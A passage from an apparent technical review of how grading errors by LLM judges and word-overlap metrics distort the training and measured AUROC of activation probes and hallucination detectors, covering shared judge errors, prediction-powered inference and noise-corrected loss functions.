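A correct reference answer helps, but a judge may not follow it. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) swapped the reference answers given to judges and found that they graded less accurately when the new reference conflicted with their own knowledge. The loss nearly vanished when the new reference matched that knowledge, so the judges could follow the instructions. A judge that sets aside a false reference could also set aside a true one and accept a wrong answer that it would have given itself.

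Using a judge from another developer reduces the overlap only slightly. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, had 15 models from five families judge the same claims. If two judges accept shares p₁ and p₂ of the false claims, and their errors have correlation ρ, the share that both accept is

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

Two judges that each accept 20% of false claims would both accept 4% if their errors were independent. With an error correlation of ρ = 0.28, they would both accept 8.5%. Gorbett and colleagues found that errors were less correlated between difference-of-means probes from two different families than between probes from the same family (0.26 compared with 0.36). But the share of false claims that both probes accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and with logistic regression probes it rose slightly.

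The same study tested whether a model's activations provide a more independent check than its written verdicts. After the researchers matched the rate at which the methods labeled claims true, two written verdicts were both wrong on 13.3% of false claims, compared with 9.1% for two difference-of-means probes. The probes did better because they were more accurate, not because their errors were more independent. Their errors were at least as correlated as those of the written verdicts (ρ = 0.28 against 0.25), although the researchers had trained the probes on the benchmarks' true labels.

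Contradictions can reveal some shared mistakes without any labels. If two judges both accept that 61 is less than 72 and also that 61 is more than 72, they share an error. For written verdicts matched in this way, contradictions accounted for 30% to 78% of the shared errors. The check misses every case where both judges accept the false claim and reject the true one, because those verdicts are consistent.

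Changing the type of judge may not help either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that language models and decision models made correlated errors when grading work against written criteria. The language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of one decision model, even at high reasoning effort. The results can't show whether this overlap came from shared training or something else, such as unstated conventions among the human raters.

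### Errors the model repeats

Shared mistakes matter most if they are also the hardest errors for a probe to detect. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, call a wrong answer a self-consistent error if the model gives it every time. They took the model's standard answer, sampled 15 more with some randomness, and checked whether all 16 meant the same thing. On science and trivia questions, the number of self-consistent errors stayed about the same or rose slightly as models grew, while other errors became much rarer. Self-consistent errors therefore make up a larger share of the errors that larger models make.

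Tan and colleagues trained and tested probes separately on the two kinds of error, with equal numbers of examples. The table gives the AUROCs for Llama-3.1-8B on TriviaQA. Semantic entropy, the second method, samples several answers and measures how much their meanings vary.

| Method | Self-consistent errors | Other errors |
|---|---|---|
| Probe | 0.79 | 0.93 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.52 | 0.92 |

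Across four models and two question sets, the probe scored 0.06 to 0.14 lower on self-consistent errors. Tan and colleagues labelled the answers with a language model that had the reference answers, so most of this gap probably comes from the activations rather than bad labels. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) reports that repeated sampling fails in a similar way. Among answers the model gave a probability of at least 95%, agreement between samples had an AUROC of only 0.535 for Mistral-7B and 0.516 for Qwen-8B.

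Probes can still help detect confident errors. *Confidently Wrong* (2026), a study of financial question answering, found that a probe added most when the model's samples agreed. In 38% to 53% of these confident errors, the model used the right figures but calculated wrongly, and the probe had one of its largest advantages on these errors. If a judge marked them as correct, the training labels would be wrong in cases where the probe adds the most.

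It is unclear how often a judge without a reference answer accepts a model's self-consistent errors. Tan and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-70B consistently repeated the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error. Adding a second model's activations also improved detection, which would be hard to explain if all models made the same errors. But a judge can accept an answer that it would not produce 16 times out of 16, so 9.6% probably underestimates the share of these errors that such a judge would accept.

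### Training detectors on realistic mistakes

*Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* comes closest to directly testing how systematic grading errors affect a hallucination detector. Its benchmark, TRIVIA+, contains 3,224 answers from three language models to questions about supplied documents, some of them very long. Annotators from a pool of eighteen checked each answer sentence by sentence against the documents. After two rounds of training, an annotator working alone was right about 77% of the time, and two who agreed were right 89% of the time. The final labels, which combine up to six votes per sentence, serve as the clean labels, though some are probably wrong.

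The researchers made four noisy versions of the training labels:

- a language model judge labelled the answers;
- dissenting annotators, picked at random, overrode the final label wherever they disagreed with it;
- individual dissenting votes, picked at random, replaced the final labels;
- random flips changed the final labels.

Only the flips are random noise in the sense used here. The paper gives a noise level of 15% for all four versions, but about 25% of the judge's labels are wrong (its accuracy was 74.9%). The judge's precision and recall imply that it accepted 18% of the unfaithful answers and rejected 29% of the faithful ones.

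The researchers then fine-tuned a Mistral model with 7 billion parameters on each version and tested it on the clean labels.

| Training labels | Share wrong | F1 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | taken as 0 | 0.663 | 0.727 |
| Language model judge | about 25% | 0.643 | 0.701 |
| Dissenting annotators | 15% | 0.638 | 0.698 |
| Dissenting votes | 15% | 0.632 | 0.684 |
| Random flips | 15% | 0.631 | 0.732 |

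The paper's introduction reports that systematic noise, as opposed to random noise, significantly hinders detection, but its results section reports no significant difference between the two. The F1 scores support the results section, since random flips lowered them as much as any other version did. The accuracies fit the introduction better, because they fell by 2.6 to 4.3 percentage points with the three systematic versions and rose slightly with random flips. The table gives one figure for each condition, without a margin of error, so chance could account for differences this small.

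Noisy labels had much less effect on two other detectors, changing their F1 by at most 0.014. Both were language model judges whose prompts drew on a few labelled examples, so a wrong label could affect them only if it was on one of those examples.

None of the three detectors is an activation probe. Fine-tuning changes the language model itself, whereas a linear probe has far fewer weights and can learn fewer of the patterns in the grader's errors. However, probes are often trained on less data, which could make them more vulnerable to those errors. The experiment shows that realistic grading mistakes can harm a trained detector, but the size of the loss may differ for probes.

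Shared mistakes had a much larger effect when the test labels were noisy. A judge with three examples in its prompt had an F1 of 0.692 on the clean labels and 0.929 on the noisy labels from the model judge. The two judges appear to use the same prompt apart from the examples, so they make many of the same mistakes, and each shared mistake counts as a success.

### Relabelling a whole category

A grader may also misjudge an entire kind of statement. Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025) deliberately introduced this kind of error in *Representational Stability of Truth in Large Language Models*. They trained linear probes on 16 models to separate true statements from all others, which included false statements, statements about fictional places and things, and statements about invented names, such as "The city of Norminsk is located in Jamoates". They then relabelled one of these categories as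 true, retrained the probe on the same activations and counted how many of its classifications changed.

Statements about invented names did the most damage. The table also gives their share of each dataset, calculated from the published counts.

| Subject | Share of statements relabelled | Verdicts that changed |
|---|---|---|
| City locations | 20% | 4.8% |
| Medical uses of drugs | 12% | 12.2% |
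| Word definitions | 29% | 40.6% |

The figure for word definitions is large partly because many labels were changed. But the number of changed labels can't be the whole explanation, because relabelling did more harm in medicine than in geography even though it affected a smaller share of the data. The position of the relabelled statements' activations also matters. The activations for invented names lay close to those for true statements. Fictional statements formed a more distant group, and relabelling them changed at most 8.2% of verdicts, although they made up a fifth of the word definitions data.

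For word definitions, about four in five of the changes went from "true" to "not true", even though the researchers had widened the category of true statements. The probe's direction had to turn so far to include the invented words that the probe stopped classifying many real definitions as true.

This change of definition was deliberate, not a grading error. But a judge that accepted every plausible claim about a name it couldn't look up would change the labels in a similar way, and language models often make errors of this kind. The results suggest that such a judge could also make the probe less reliable on statements the judge had graded correctly.

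### Patterns that accurate labels leave in place

Even when every label is correct, a probe can learn an irrelevant feature if that feature is more common among wrong answers in the dataset. *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from RAGTruth, a human-labelled benchmark that includes answering questions, summarising, and turning structured data into text. Human labellers marked 86% of Llama-2-7B's data-to-text answers as hallucinated, compared with 52% and 46% for the other two tasks.

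A rule that labels every data-to-text answer as hallucinated and every other answer as not hallucinated has an AUROC of 0.712. On the same data, the probe of Azaria and Mitchell scored 0.704 and the leading detector scored 0.746. A linear probe could also identify data-to-text prompts perfectly from the activations. Dubanowska and colleagues' logistic regression reached 0.80 on the mixed data but only 0.64 to 0.69 within each task. Testing within groups reveals this reliance on the task, and it would also reveal a probe's reliance on length if the test labels were correct.

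The way a benchmark presents its answers can create an even stronger pattern. *PARALLAX* (Hussain and Kantarcioglu, 2026) compared 22 detection methods on six benchmarks, four of which put both a correct and a hallucinated answer into the prompt. On one of these four, HaluEval, a simple measure of word similarity reached an AUROC of 0.98 without using any activations. A probe that combined several layers scored 0.96 there, but only 0.62 when the model wrote its own answers. The probe's high score therefore came mostly from the wording of the supplied answers, and checking the labels more carefully would not have changed that wording.

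HaluBench and RAGTruth are the two benchmarks with freely written answers. The layer-combining probe and a version of Azaria and Mitchell's probe both scored 0.91 on HaluBench, but 0.47 and 0.46 on RAGTruth. Experts labelled RAGTruth, while Hussain and Kantarcioglu say an automated judge labelled HaluBench. Some of the 0.91 could therefore come from predicting how that judge tends to grade. Word similarity alone scored 0.77 on HaluBench according to the paper's results table, but near 0.50 according to another passage.

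The gap may also have other causes. Hussain and Kantarcioglu used only 500 answers from each of these benchmarks, 400 of them for training, and Dubanowska and colleagues did better than chance on RAGTruth. Relabeling a sample of HaluBench by hand would show how much of the 0.91 comes from the judge.

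## What noisy labels do to a probe's measured score

Researchers usually split one set of graded answers into a training part and a test part, so the grader's mistakes end up in both. Training on wrong labels changes the probe itself, while testing on them changes only its reported score.

Random grading errors can lower a probe's measured score much more than they harm the probe itself. In the earlier example with 1,000 training answers, 30% of them wrong, the difference-of-means probe reached a true AUROC of 0.83 when trained on true labels and 0.80 when trained on the grader's labels. The table adds the score each probe would get on a large test set labelled by the same grader.

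| Training labels | Tested on true labels | Tested on the grader's labels |
|---|---|---|
| True | 0.83 | 0.70 |
| Grader's | 0.80 | 0.68 |

Someone who used the grader's labels throughout would report 0.68 and might give up on a probe whose real AUROC is 0.80.

### Errors unrelated to the probe's score

With a grader's labels, AUROC compares each answer labelled wrong with each answer labelled right. The running example has 410 × 590 = 241,900 such pairs. Either label in a pair can be false, so there are four kinds of pair. A is the probe's true AUROC.

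| Answer labelled wrong is | Answer labelled right is | Share of pairs | Chance that the probe agrees with the labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| wrong | right | 62.5% | A |
| right | right | 32.4% | 0.5 |
| wrong | wrong | 3.3% | 0.5 |
| right | wrong | 1.7% | 1 − A |

The last column is based on the assumption that the grader's mistakes are unrelated to the probe's score, both among the wrong answers and among the right ones. If the grader marks one of two right answers as wrong, the probe is then equally likely to score either one higher.

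The measured AUROC is the average of the last column, weighted by the shares. Santilli and colleagues derive it in an appendix, where PPV and NPV go by the names TNR and TPR. In the terms used here,

measured AUROC = PPV·NPV·A + (1 − PPV)(1 − NPV)(1 − A) + 0.5·[PPV(1 − NPV) + (1 − PPV)NPV],

which simplifies to

measured AUROC − 0.5 = (PPV + NPV − 1)(A − 0.5).

The factor PPV + NPV − 1 is 0.61 in the running example. A probe with a true AUROC of 0.90 therefore has a measured AUROC of 0.74, and a perfect probe has one of 0.80. The paper's appendix shows that the measured value is biased towards 0.5, although the main text calls it "noisy but unbiased".

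The scores of all methods tested on the same labels shrink by the same factor, so on a large enough test set the methods' order stays correct as long as PPV + NPV is above 1. The gaps between scores shrink too, so telling two probes apart in the running example takes roughly 2.7 times as many test answers.

Random label errors lower the measured scores of good detectors more than those of weak ones. Amit, Galil and El-Yaniv (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth*, point out that flipping 10% of labels at random lowers a perfect method's score from 1.00 to 0.90 but leaves a guessing method's at 0.50. Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods*, give an equivalent formula for the measured score, A(1 − 2p) + p, where A is the score with correct labels and p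 is the flip rate. Both results hold when half the answers are wrong. If only 10% are wrong, the same 10% flip rate lowers a perfect method's score to 0.74.

The share of wrong answers matters because it changes PPV and NPV. Here is the running example's grader again, with m = 0.10 and f = 0.20, on models of different quality:

| Share of answers that are wrong | Measured AUROC if the true value is 0.90 | Measured AUROC of a perfect probe |
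|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.78 | 0.85 |
| 30% | 0.74 | 0.80 |
| 10% | 0.63 | 0.66 |
| 5% | 0.57 | 0.59 |

Grading errors could make a probe seem to have stopped working on a more accurate successor model, even if it works as well as it did on the old one. They can mislead comparisons between datasets in the same way, even when every error is random.

Anyone who knows PPV and NPV can reverse the formula by dividing the measured AUROC's distance from 0.5 by the factor. This turns 0.74 back into 0.90 but also multiplies the margin of error by 1.65. Sometimes the result is impossible. In the running example, a measured AUROC of 0.85 would imply a true value of 1.08, which is above the maximum of 1. If the test set is large and the estimates of PPV and NPV are good, such a result shows that the grading errors are related to the probe's score, contrary to the formula's assumption.

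### Errors related to the score

In the earlier length example, the grader rejects 35% of long right answers and 5% of short right answers, and length is unrelated to correctness. A detector that calls long answers wrong and short answers right therefore has a true AUROC of 0.5. But 63% of the answers labelled wrong are long, compared with 41% of those labelled right, so its measured AUROC is 0.5 + (0.63 − 0.41)/2 = 0.61.

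In general, the measured score is too high when the grader tends to reject right answers that the detector also rates as likely wrong, or to accept wrong answers that the detector also rates as likely right. It is too low when the grader's errors tend to contradict the detector's ratings. Answer length is only one possible link between the two. Santilli and colleagues suggest rare words as another, since they can make a model less certain and also reduce the answer's overlap with the reference.

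Medical statisticians have long known this problem from evaluating one diagnostic test against another. *A Meta-Analysis of Typhoid Diagnostic Accuracy Studies* gives an example in which the reference test misses half of all cases but never gives a false positive. A new test that detects 80% of cases appears to detect 80% against this reference if the two tests' results are independent among the sick, but 96% if those results have a correlation of 0.4.

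A few labeling errors can also matter if they fall in unlucky places. Amit and colleagues show that e false labels in a test set of N answers can move the AUROC by up to about 2e/N when half the answers are wrong. Twenty false labels in a test set of 1,000 could therefore shift it by 0.04, about the size of many reported improvements.

### How the grader changes the ranking

Santilli and colleagues tested how much this matters in practice. Four models of about 7 billion parameters answered questions from TriviaQA, SQuAD, NQ-Open and SimpleQA with one-sentence answers. The researchers scored eight detection methods and two measures of answer length, varying only the grader. They used seven kinds of grader, some with several cut-offs.

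Two of the eight methods were logistic regression probes that read the activation at the final answer token. One was trained on ROUGE-L labels and the other on the verdicts of a language model judge, Qwen2.5-72B. The table shows the rank correlation of each method's confidence with answer length and with the labels of two graders. For comparison, it includes a rule that assigns higher confidence to shorter answers.

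| Method | Answer length | ROUGE-L F1, cut-off 0.3 | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe trained on ROUGE labels | −0.7 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Probe trained on judge labels | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Sequence probability | −0.9 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Perplexity | 0.3 | −0.2 | 0.2 |
| Semantic entropy, length-normalised | −0.3 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Shortness of the answer | −1.0 | 0.6 | 0.0 |

Sequence probability is the product of the probabilities of the answer's tokens, so it falls with every extra token. Perplexity uses the average log-probability per token, which removes most of the effect of length.

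With ROUGE labels, the ROUGE-trained probe ties with sequence probability for the highest correlation of the eight methods, although answer shortness alone correlates more strongly with the labels than either. With the judge's labels, the judge-trained probe has the highest correlation, and the ROUGE-trained probe's correlation drops close to zero. When half the answers are right, correlations of 0.4 and 0.1 correspond to AUROCs of about 0.73 and 0.56. The two probes' scores have a correlation of only 0.1, even though both probes read the same activations.

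The ROUGE-trained probe had evidently learned mostly to measure length. The paper's figures give the training labels as ROUGE-L F1 above 0.5, but an appendix gives ROUGE-L recall. The strong correlation with length suggests that the labels used F1, because recall doesn't penalize extra words.

Averaged over all models and datasets, the length measures performed comparably to real detectors under most word-overlap and embedding graders but came last under the judges. The three graders that had agreed most with people (the prompted judge, AlignScore and ROUGE-L recall) also produced more consistent rankings of the methods. Santilli and colleagues think length may explain why sequence probability did so well in an earlier benchmark that used ROUGE.

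*The Illusion of Progress* reports the scores themselves. The table shows scores for five of the paper's nine methods on Mistral's answers to NQ-Open, with no example answers in the prompt. Eigenscore measures how much the activations of several sampled answers differ.

| Method | AUROC, ROUGE labels | AUROC, judge labels | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer length | 0.934 | 0.634 | −0.300 |
| Eigenscore | 0.873 | 0.669 | −0.204 |
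| Perplexity | 0.852 | 0.584 | −0.268 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.836 | 0.729 | −0.107 |
| Length-normalised entropy | 0.718 | 0.645 | −0.073 |

Answer length falls from first to sixth among the nine, and semantic entropy rises from sixth to first. The paper reports a 45.9% drop for perplexity, but this divides the change by the lower score. Dividing by the higher score gives 31%. Perhaps the most useful comparison is with guessing, which scores 0.5. Perplexity's lead over guessing shrinks from 0.352 to 0.084.

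Random grading errors can't explain these scores. ROUGE accepted 7.8% of the answers as correct, while the judge accepted 39.0%. If the judge was right, at most 66% of the answers ROUGE marked wrong were actually wrong (a PPV of 0.66). Even a perfect detector would then have scored at most 0.83 if ROUGE's errors were random. Six of the nine methods scored above 0.83.

The size of the effect depends on the model and the prompt. With five sample answers in the prompt, perplexity's score fell by 0.172 instead of 0.268. For Llama on TriviaQA, several scores rose when the judge replaced ROUGE, including perplexity's, which rose from 0.733 to 0.789.

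In another experiment, the researchers repeated the sentences in Mistral's answers, which added no information. On NQ-Open, the AUROC with ROUGE labels rose from 0.852 to 0.935 after one repetition and 0.964 after four.

Length may still carry some information about correctness, since it scored 0.634 with the judge's labels. Wrong answers could be longer, for example because a model elaborates on its first mistake. The judge could also have a mild length bias. Santilli and colleagues found no correlation between length and their judge's verdicts, but they used a different judge and asked for full sentences.

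If the grader can change the ranking, a researcher can pick a grader that favours a particular method. Ielanskyi and colleagues measured how often each of 14 methods ranked in the top three, first using an average over many judges and then using whichever grader suited the method best. Perplexity's share of top-three rankings rose from 12.5% of cases to 44.4%, and answer length's rose from 31.2% to 56.2%. All but one of the methods gained. This can happen unintentionally, because published work uses many different graders and cut-offs.

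### Training and testing with the same grader

A probe trained on a grader's labels is especially likely to share that grader's mistakes. If a probe copied the running example's grader exactly, it would score an AUROC of 1.00 on that grader's labels, although its true AUROC would be 0.85. A probe that detected errors perfectly would score only 0.80 on the same labels.

A probe can copy only the grader's mistakes it can predict from the activations, so real cases are less extreme. The next table uses the Gaussian activations from the length example to compare a difference-of-means probe trained on true labels with three trained on the grader's labels, all with unlimited data. The three differ in how far length shifts the activations relative to how far correctness does.

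| Training labels | Shift from length | True AUROC | AUROC on the grader's labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | any | 0.85 | 0.71 |
| Grader's | equal | 0.83 | 0.73 |
| Grader's | twice as large | 0.73 | 0.72 |
| Grader's | three times as large | 0.64 | 0.69 |

The best probe scores lower than two worse ones when all three are scored on the grader's labels. When length shifts the activations twice as far as correctness does, a drop of 0.12 on the true labels appears as a gain of 0.01 on the grader's. Researchers who use the grader's labels to choose a layer or token will tend to pick the one that best encodes the grader's biases.

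Testing a probe on held-out answers doesn't expose a grader's systematic errors, because the same kinds of errors occur in the training and test labels. Some standard checks miss them too. Hussain and Kantarcioglu apply three checks to every AUROC above 0.85: they resample the test set 1,000 times, shuffle the test labels 30 times to confirm that the score falls to about 0.5, and compare the probe with a baseline that uses only the text. The resampled sets contain the same grading errors, and shuffling gives about 0.5 whether or not the original labels were correct. Only the comparison with the text baseline could reveal a grading bias, such as one related to answer length, but it can't distinguish that bias from a real difference between right and wrong answers.

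The most misleading comparison is between a probe trained on the grader's labels and a method that wasn't, such as semantic entropy. *A general framework for comparative Bayesian meta-analysis of diagnostic studies* similarly found, in simulated medical tests, that an imperfect reference caused only limited bias in the difference between two tests' accuracy, except when one test's errors were strongly correlated with the reference's and the other's weren't.

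Changing the grader used for training can make a probe seem to improve or get worse when it hasn't. If a laboratory switches from ROUGE to a judge for training but keeps ROUGE for testing, the new probe may well score worse even though it detects mistakes better.

### Gold labels, other graders and exact answers

The most reliable remedy is a gold test set, in which people check each answer carefully. It removes both the shrinkage and the bias, even if the training labels stay as they are. But small test sets give imprecise scores. With 200 gold labels, 60 of them for wrong answers, an AUROC of 0.85 has a standard error of about 0.03, so the 95% interval runs from roughly 0.79 to 0.91. A thousand labels narrow the interval to about 0.03 on either side of the score. If only 5% of the answers are wrong, a set of 200 includes about ten wrong answers, and the standard error roughly doubles.

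Testing with a different grader takes little work beyond running it. The new grader can make errors, as long as they are unrelated to the first grader's biases. In the length example with the twofold shift, a second grader with the same m and f but random errors would score the probe trained on true labels at 0.71 and the other probe at 0.64. Both scores are too low, but their order is right. A judge is a sensible test for a probe trained on ROUGE labels, but a second judge is a weaker test for a probe trained on a judge's labels, because language models share many mistakes. Santilli and colleagues also warn against using one model as both the judge and part of the detection method.

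Ielanskyi and colleagues propose calculating the AUROC separately with each judge's labels and taking the mean. With one judge, the standard deviation of a method's score reached 0.04. Averaging over four judges halved it, and using more than about ten reduced it little further. The halving follows from the calculation, because they drew judges at random, with replacement, from the same 14 sets of verdicts, and the standard deviation of an average of four such draws is always half that of a single draw. Averaging makes the score depend less on which judge is chosen, but it doesn't remove errors that all 14 judges share.

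Some tasks need no grader. Amit and colleagues built tasks such as matrix multiplication and DNA translation, where a program can compute the only correct output. Ielanskyi and colleagues recommend coding tasks, where the code either passes its tests or fails. These labels are easy to produce and nearly free of error, but a probe that detects mistakes in matrix multiplication may not detect them in biographies.

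### Prediction-powered inference

A researcher with a few gold labels and many graded answers can combine them using prediction-powered inference, as in the earlier estimate of the share of wrong answers. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) introduced the method for averages and several other statistics. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) notes that the estimate of an average is unbiased for any fixed weight λ, even if the grader is biased. The grader's bias is the same in the large set and the gold sample, so it cancels out.

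AUROC compares pairs of answers, so it isn't a simple average, but the same idea works in large samples:

estimate = (AUROC with gold labels on the gold sample) + λ·(AUROC with the grader's labels on the large set − AUROC with the grader's labels on the gold sample).

Suppose a probe scores 0.87 on 200 answers with gold labels. With the grader's labels, it scores 0.75 on the same 200 answers and 0.71 on 1,000 others. The gold sample was probably slightly easier for the probe than the others. With λ = 0.3, the estimate is 0.87 + 0.3 × (0.71 − 0.75), or 0.86.

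This still requires gold labels, and it can reduce the number needed by only a little. For a probe with a true AUROC of 0.85, Gaussian scores and the running example's random errors, the best λ is about 0.3. With the 1,000 extra answers, 200 gold labels then estimate AUROC about as precisely as 245 would alone. Unlimited extra answers would raise this only to about 257. The gain is smaller than when estimating the share of wrong answers, because AUROC depends on which answers are wrong as well as how many.

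With very few gold labels, the method can do worse than using the gold labels alone, because the researcher has to estimate λ from the same small sample. *No Free Lunch* (Mani, Xu and colleagues, 2025) proves that for averages of Gaussian data, the tuned version beats the gold labels alone only if the correlation between the two kinds of label is at least 1/√(n − 2), where n is the number of gold labels. This threshold is 0.07 for 200 gold labels and 0.24 for 20. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) gives formulas for choosing n in advance and warns that researchers who count predictions as gold labels when planning will collect too few gold labels.

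Methods that assume more about the data can need fewer labels. *Evaluating multiple models using labeled and unlabeled data* (Shanmugam, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2025) models the true labels and the scores of several classifiers together, then calculates the AUROC from the fitted model. In simulations with gold labels for 10% of the items, *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) found that a model of the grader's repeated verdicts estimated the share of positive items with a smaller error than prediction-powered inference. Both methods were approximately unbiased. Without any gold labels, the same model overestimated that share by 0.21 when the classes were hard to separate.

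## Losses that allow for noisy labels

Researchers who have to train a probe on a grader's labels can reduce the damage from false ones by changing the loss, the quantity that training minimises. Corrected losses use the grader's miss rate m and false-alarm rate f to cancel the effect of its errors on average. Robust losses need neither rate, and most limit the influence of labels that contradict the probe's predictions. Most tests of both have used large neural networks and random label errors, so it isn't obvious that either kind of loss helps a linear probe.

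### An unbiased loss

Write ℓ₁ = −log p for the logistic loss of an answer against the label "wrong", and ℓ₀ = −log(1 − p) for its loss against the label "right". Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues (2013), in *Learning with Noisy Labels*, replace them with

- labelled wrong: [(1 − f)ℓ₁ − mℓ₀] / (1 − m − f);
- labelled right: [(1 − m)ℓ₀ − fℓ₁] / (1 − m − f).

In the running example, with m = 0.10 and f = 0.20, these are (0.8ℓ₁ − 0.1ℓ₀)/0.7 and (0.9ℓ₀ − 0.2ℓ₁)/0.7. The grader marks 90% of wrong answers wrong and 10% right, so the average corrected loss of a wrong answer is

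[0.9(0.8ℓ₁ − 0.1ℓ₀) + 0.1(0.9ℓ₀ − 0.2ℓ₁)] / 0.7 = 0.7ℓ₁/0.7 = ℓ₁.

For a right answer, the grader's shares are 20% and 80%, and the same calculation gives ℓ₀. So on average, the corrected loss equals the loss on true labels, whatever the probe predicts.

For a logistic probe, this comes down to changing the labels. The corrected loss is the same as ordinary logistic regression with each label ỹ replaced by

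(ỹ − f) / (1 − m − f),

which is the Rogan–Gladen correction applied to a single answer. "Wrong" becomes 1.14 instead of 1, and "right" becomes −0.29 instead of 0.

Natarajan and colleagues prove that the corrected logistic loss is still convex, so training can't get stuck in a poor local minimum. But the loss no longer has a lower limit. Once an answer labelled as wrong has a high score, each further unit of score lowers its loss by about 0.14. If a probe has more weights than training answers, training can therefore drive the loss towards minus infinity unless there is a penalty on large weights.

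Dividing by 1 − m − f also makes the labels more extreme as the grader gets worse. With m = 0.4 and f = 0.5, they become 5 and −5, although the true values are still 1 and 0. Errors that large cancel out only over many answers. Natarajan and colleagues' guarantee contains the factor (1 + |m − f|)/(1 − m − f), which is 1.57 in the running example and 11 for this worse grader. Such guarantees usually improve with the square root of the number of answers, so getting the same guarantee with the worse grader would take about 49 times as many answers.

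### Forward correction

*Making Deep Neural Networks Robust to Label Noise* (Patrini, Rozza and colleagues, 2016) extends the unbiased loss to many classes under the name "backward correction" and compares it with "forward correction", which changes the predictions instead of the labels. With forward correction, the probe's output p still estimates the chance that an answer is wrong, but the training loss compares the label with the chance that the grader would mark the answer wrong, f + (1 − m − f)p. In the running example, the loss is −log(0.2 + 0.7p) for an answer labelled wrong and −log(0.8 − 0.7p) for one labelled right.

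The two corrections respond very differently to a label that contradicts a confident probe. Suppose the probe gives an answer a 99% chance of being wrong, but the grader marked it right. The label's influence on the probe is the slope of the loss with respect to the score w·x + b, which is 0.99 for ordinary logistic regression, 1.28 for the unbiased loss and only 0.06 for forward correction. The unbiased loss gives the false label more influence than ordinary logistic regression does, and relies on extra influence from the correct labels to balance it. Forward correction gives the label little influence because it treats it as a probable grading mistake.

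The drawbacks of forward correction are that its loss isn't convex and its guarantee is weaker than that of the unbiased loss. Patrini and colleagues prove that with unlimited data, forward correction gives the same result as training on true labels, provided the model can represent the true probabilities. The unbiased loss doesn't need that condition.

Neither correction stops a probe from memorising. Zhang and Sabuncu (2018), in *Generalized Cross Entropy Loss for Training Deep Neural Networks with Noisy Labels*, point out that a network able to memorise its training set minimises the forward loss by predicting every noisy label exactly. In the running example, a probe that knew every true label would have an average forward loss of about 0.45, while one that memorised the grader's labels would reach 0.17. *Label Noise: Correcting the Forward-Correction* (2023) proposes a lower bound on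 the training loss for this reason. In this example, an average loss below 0.45 on a large training set would be a sign of memorising.

Patrini and colleagues tested both corrections on film reviews labelled positive or negative. They flipped 5% of the labels in one class and 40% in the other, then measured accuracy on clean labels. The LSTM in the table is a network that reads a review word by word.

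| Training loss | Word-embedding network | LSTM |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, no flipped labels | 86.7% | 87.8% |
| Ordinary | 58.1% | 71.4% |
| Unbiased, true rates | 82.1% | 83.6% |
| Forward, true rates | 80.9% | 84.7% |
| Unbiased, estimated rates | 77.0% | 82.3% |
| Forward, estimated rates | 73.0% | 84.2% |

These gains probably overstate the benefit for a probe that only has to rank answers. With such one-sided flips, a noisy probability of 0.5 corresponds to a true probability of 0.82, so an uncorrected network that ranks reviews well would still misclassify many of them at a cut-off of 0.5. Moving the cut-off might have recovered much of the lost accuracy. Patrini and colleagues also flipped 10% of labels equally in both directions, which leaves the best cut-off at 0.5. In that test, the corrections raised the word-embedding network's accuracy only from 84.6% to 85.3%.

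### When the rates are wrong

In practice, m and f come from a gold sample or another estimate described earlier. The sample of 200 gold labels gave a 95% interval of 0.14 to 0.27 for f. The next table shows how errors of that size affect a flexible probe trained with either correction on unlimited data. The value of m is correct in every row except the first.

| False-alarm rate used | Output for an answer certain to be right | Output for an answer with a 30% chance of being wrong | True chance of error at an output of 0.5 |
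|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.20 | 0.41 | 0.43 |
| 0.14 | 0.08 | 0.36 | 0.46 |
| 0.20 (true value) | 0 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| 0.27 | 0 | 0.22 | 0.55 |

If the correction uses the values f′ and m′ in place of the true f and m, the false-alarm rate left over is (f − f′)/(1 − m′ − f′), and the formula for m is analogous. When f′ is too low, some of the grader's noise remains. When f′ is too high, the leftover rate is negative, so the average corrected label of an obviously right answer is below zero and training pushes its score down without limit. Here that affects answers with a true chance of error below 10%, whose predicted chances of error all end up at or near zero.

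Apart from those ties, wrong rates distort the probabilities but not the order of the answers. This may explain why Natarajan and colleagues found their method fairly robust on six standard datasets. When they changed both rates by up to 0.4, accuracy mostly stayed close to its level with the true rates. But their main comparison doesn't include uncorrected logistic regression, so it doesn't measure how much the correction helped.

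### What the correction does for a linear probe

For some probes, the unbiased correction can't change the ranking. A least-squares probe gets the same direction from labels of 1.14 and −0.29 as from labels of 1 and 0, because the correction only rescales and shifts the labels. The same is true of the difference of means, and of logistic regression with a penalty strong enough to push it towards the difference of means.

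Logistic regression with a weak penalty could gain more, but it gains little in the textbook case, where right and wrong answers form two round Gaussian clouds, the best possible AUROC is 0.85, and there are many more answers than dimensions. Plain logistic regression already finds the true direction there, so the losses differ only in how many answers they need to find it. The table gives that number for the running example's grader, relative to logistic regression on true labels.

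| Loss | Answers needed |
|---|---|
| Ordinary logistic loss | 2.9 times as many |
| Unbiased loss | 3.1 times as many |
| Forward correction | 2.5 times as many |

The unbiased loss does slightly worse than an uncorrected loss. Forward correction needs about an eighth fewer answers than the uncorrected loss because it uses the correct formula for the probability of each label, which makes it the maximum-likelihood method. None of the corrections comes close to undoing the harm done by the noise.

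The corrections matter more when the activations are distributed in a way that makes plain logistic regression fail. On Long and Servedio's small dataset, random label flips make logistic regression misclassify half of the answers. Both corrected losses separate the classes perfectly on this dataset, given unlimited data and the true flip rates. It isn't known how often real activations resemble this dataset.

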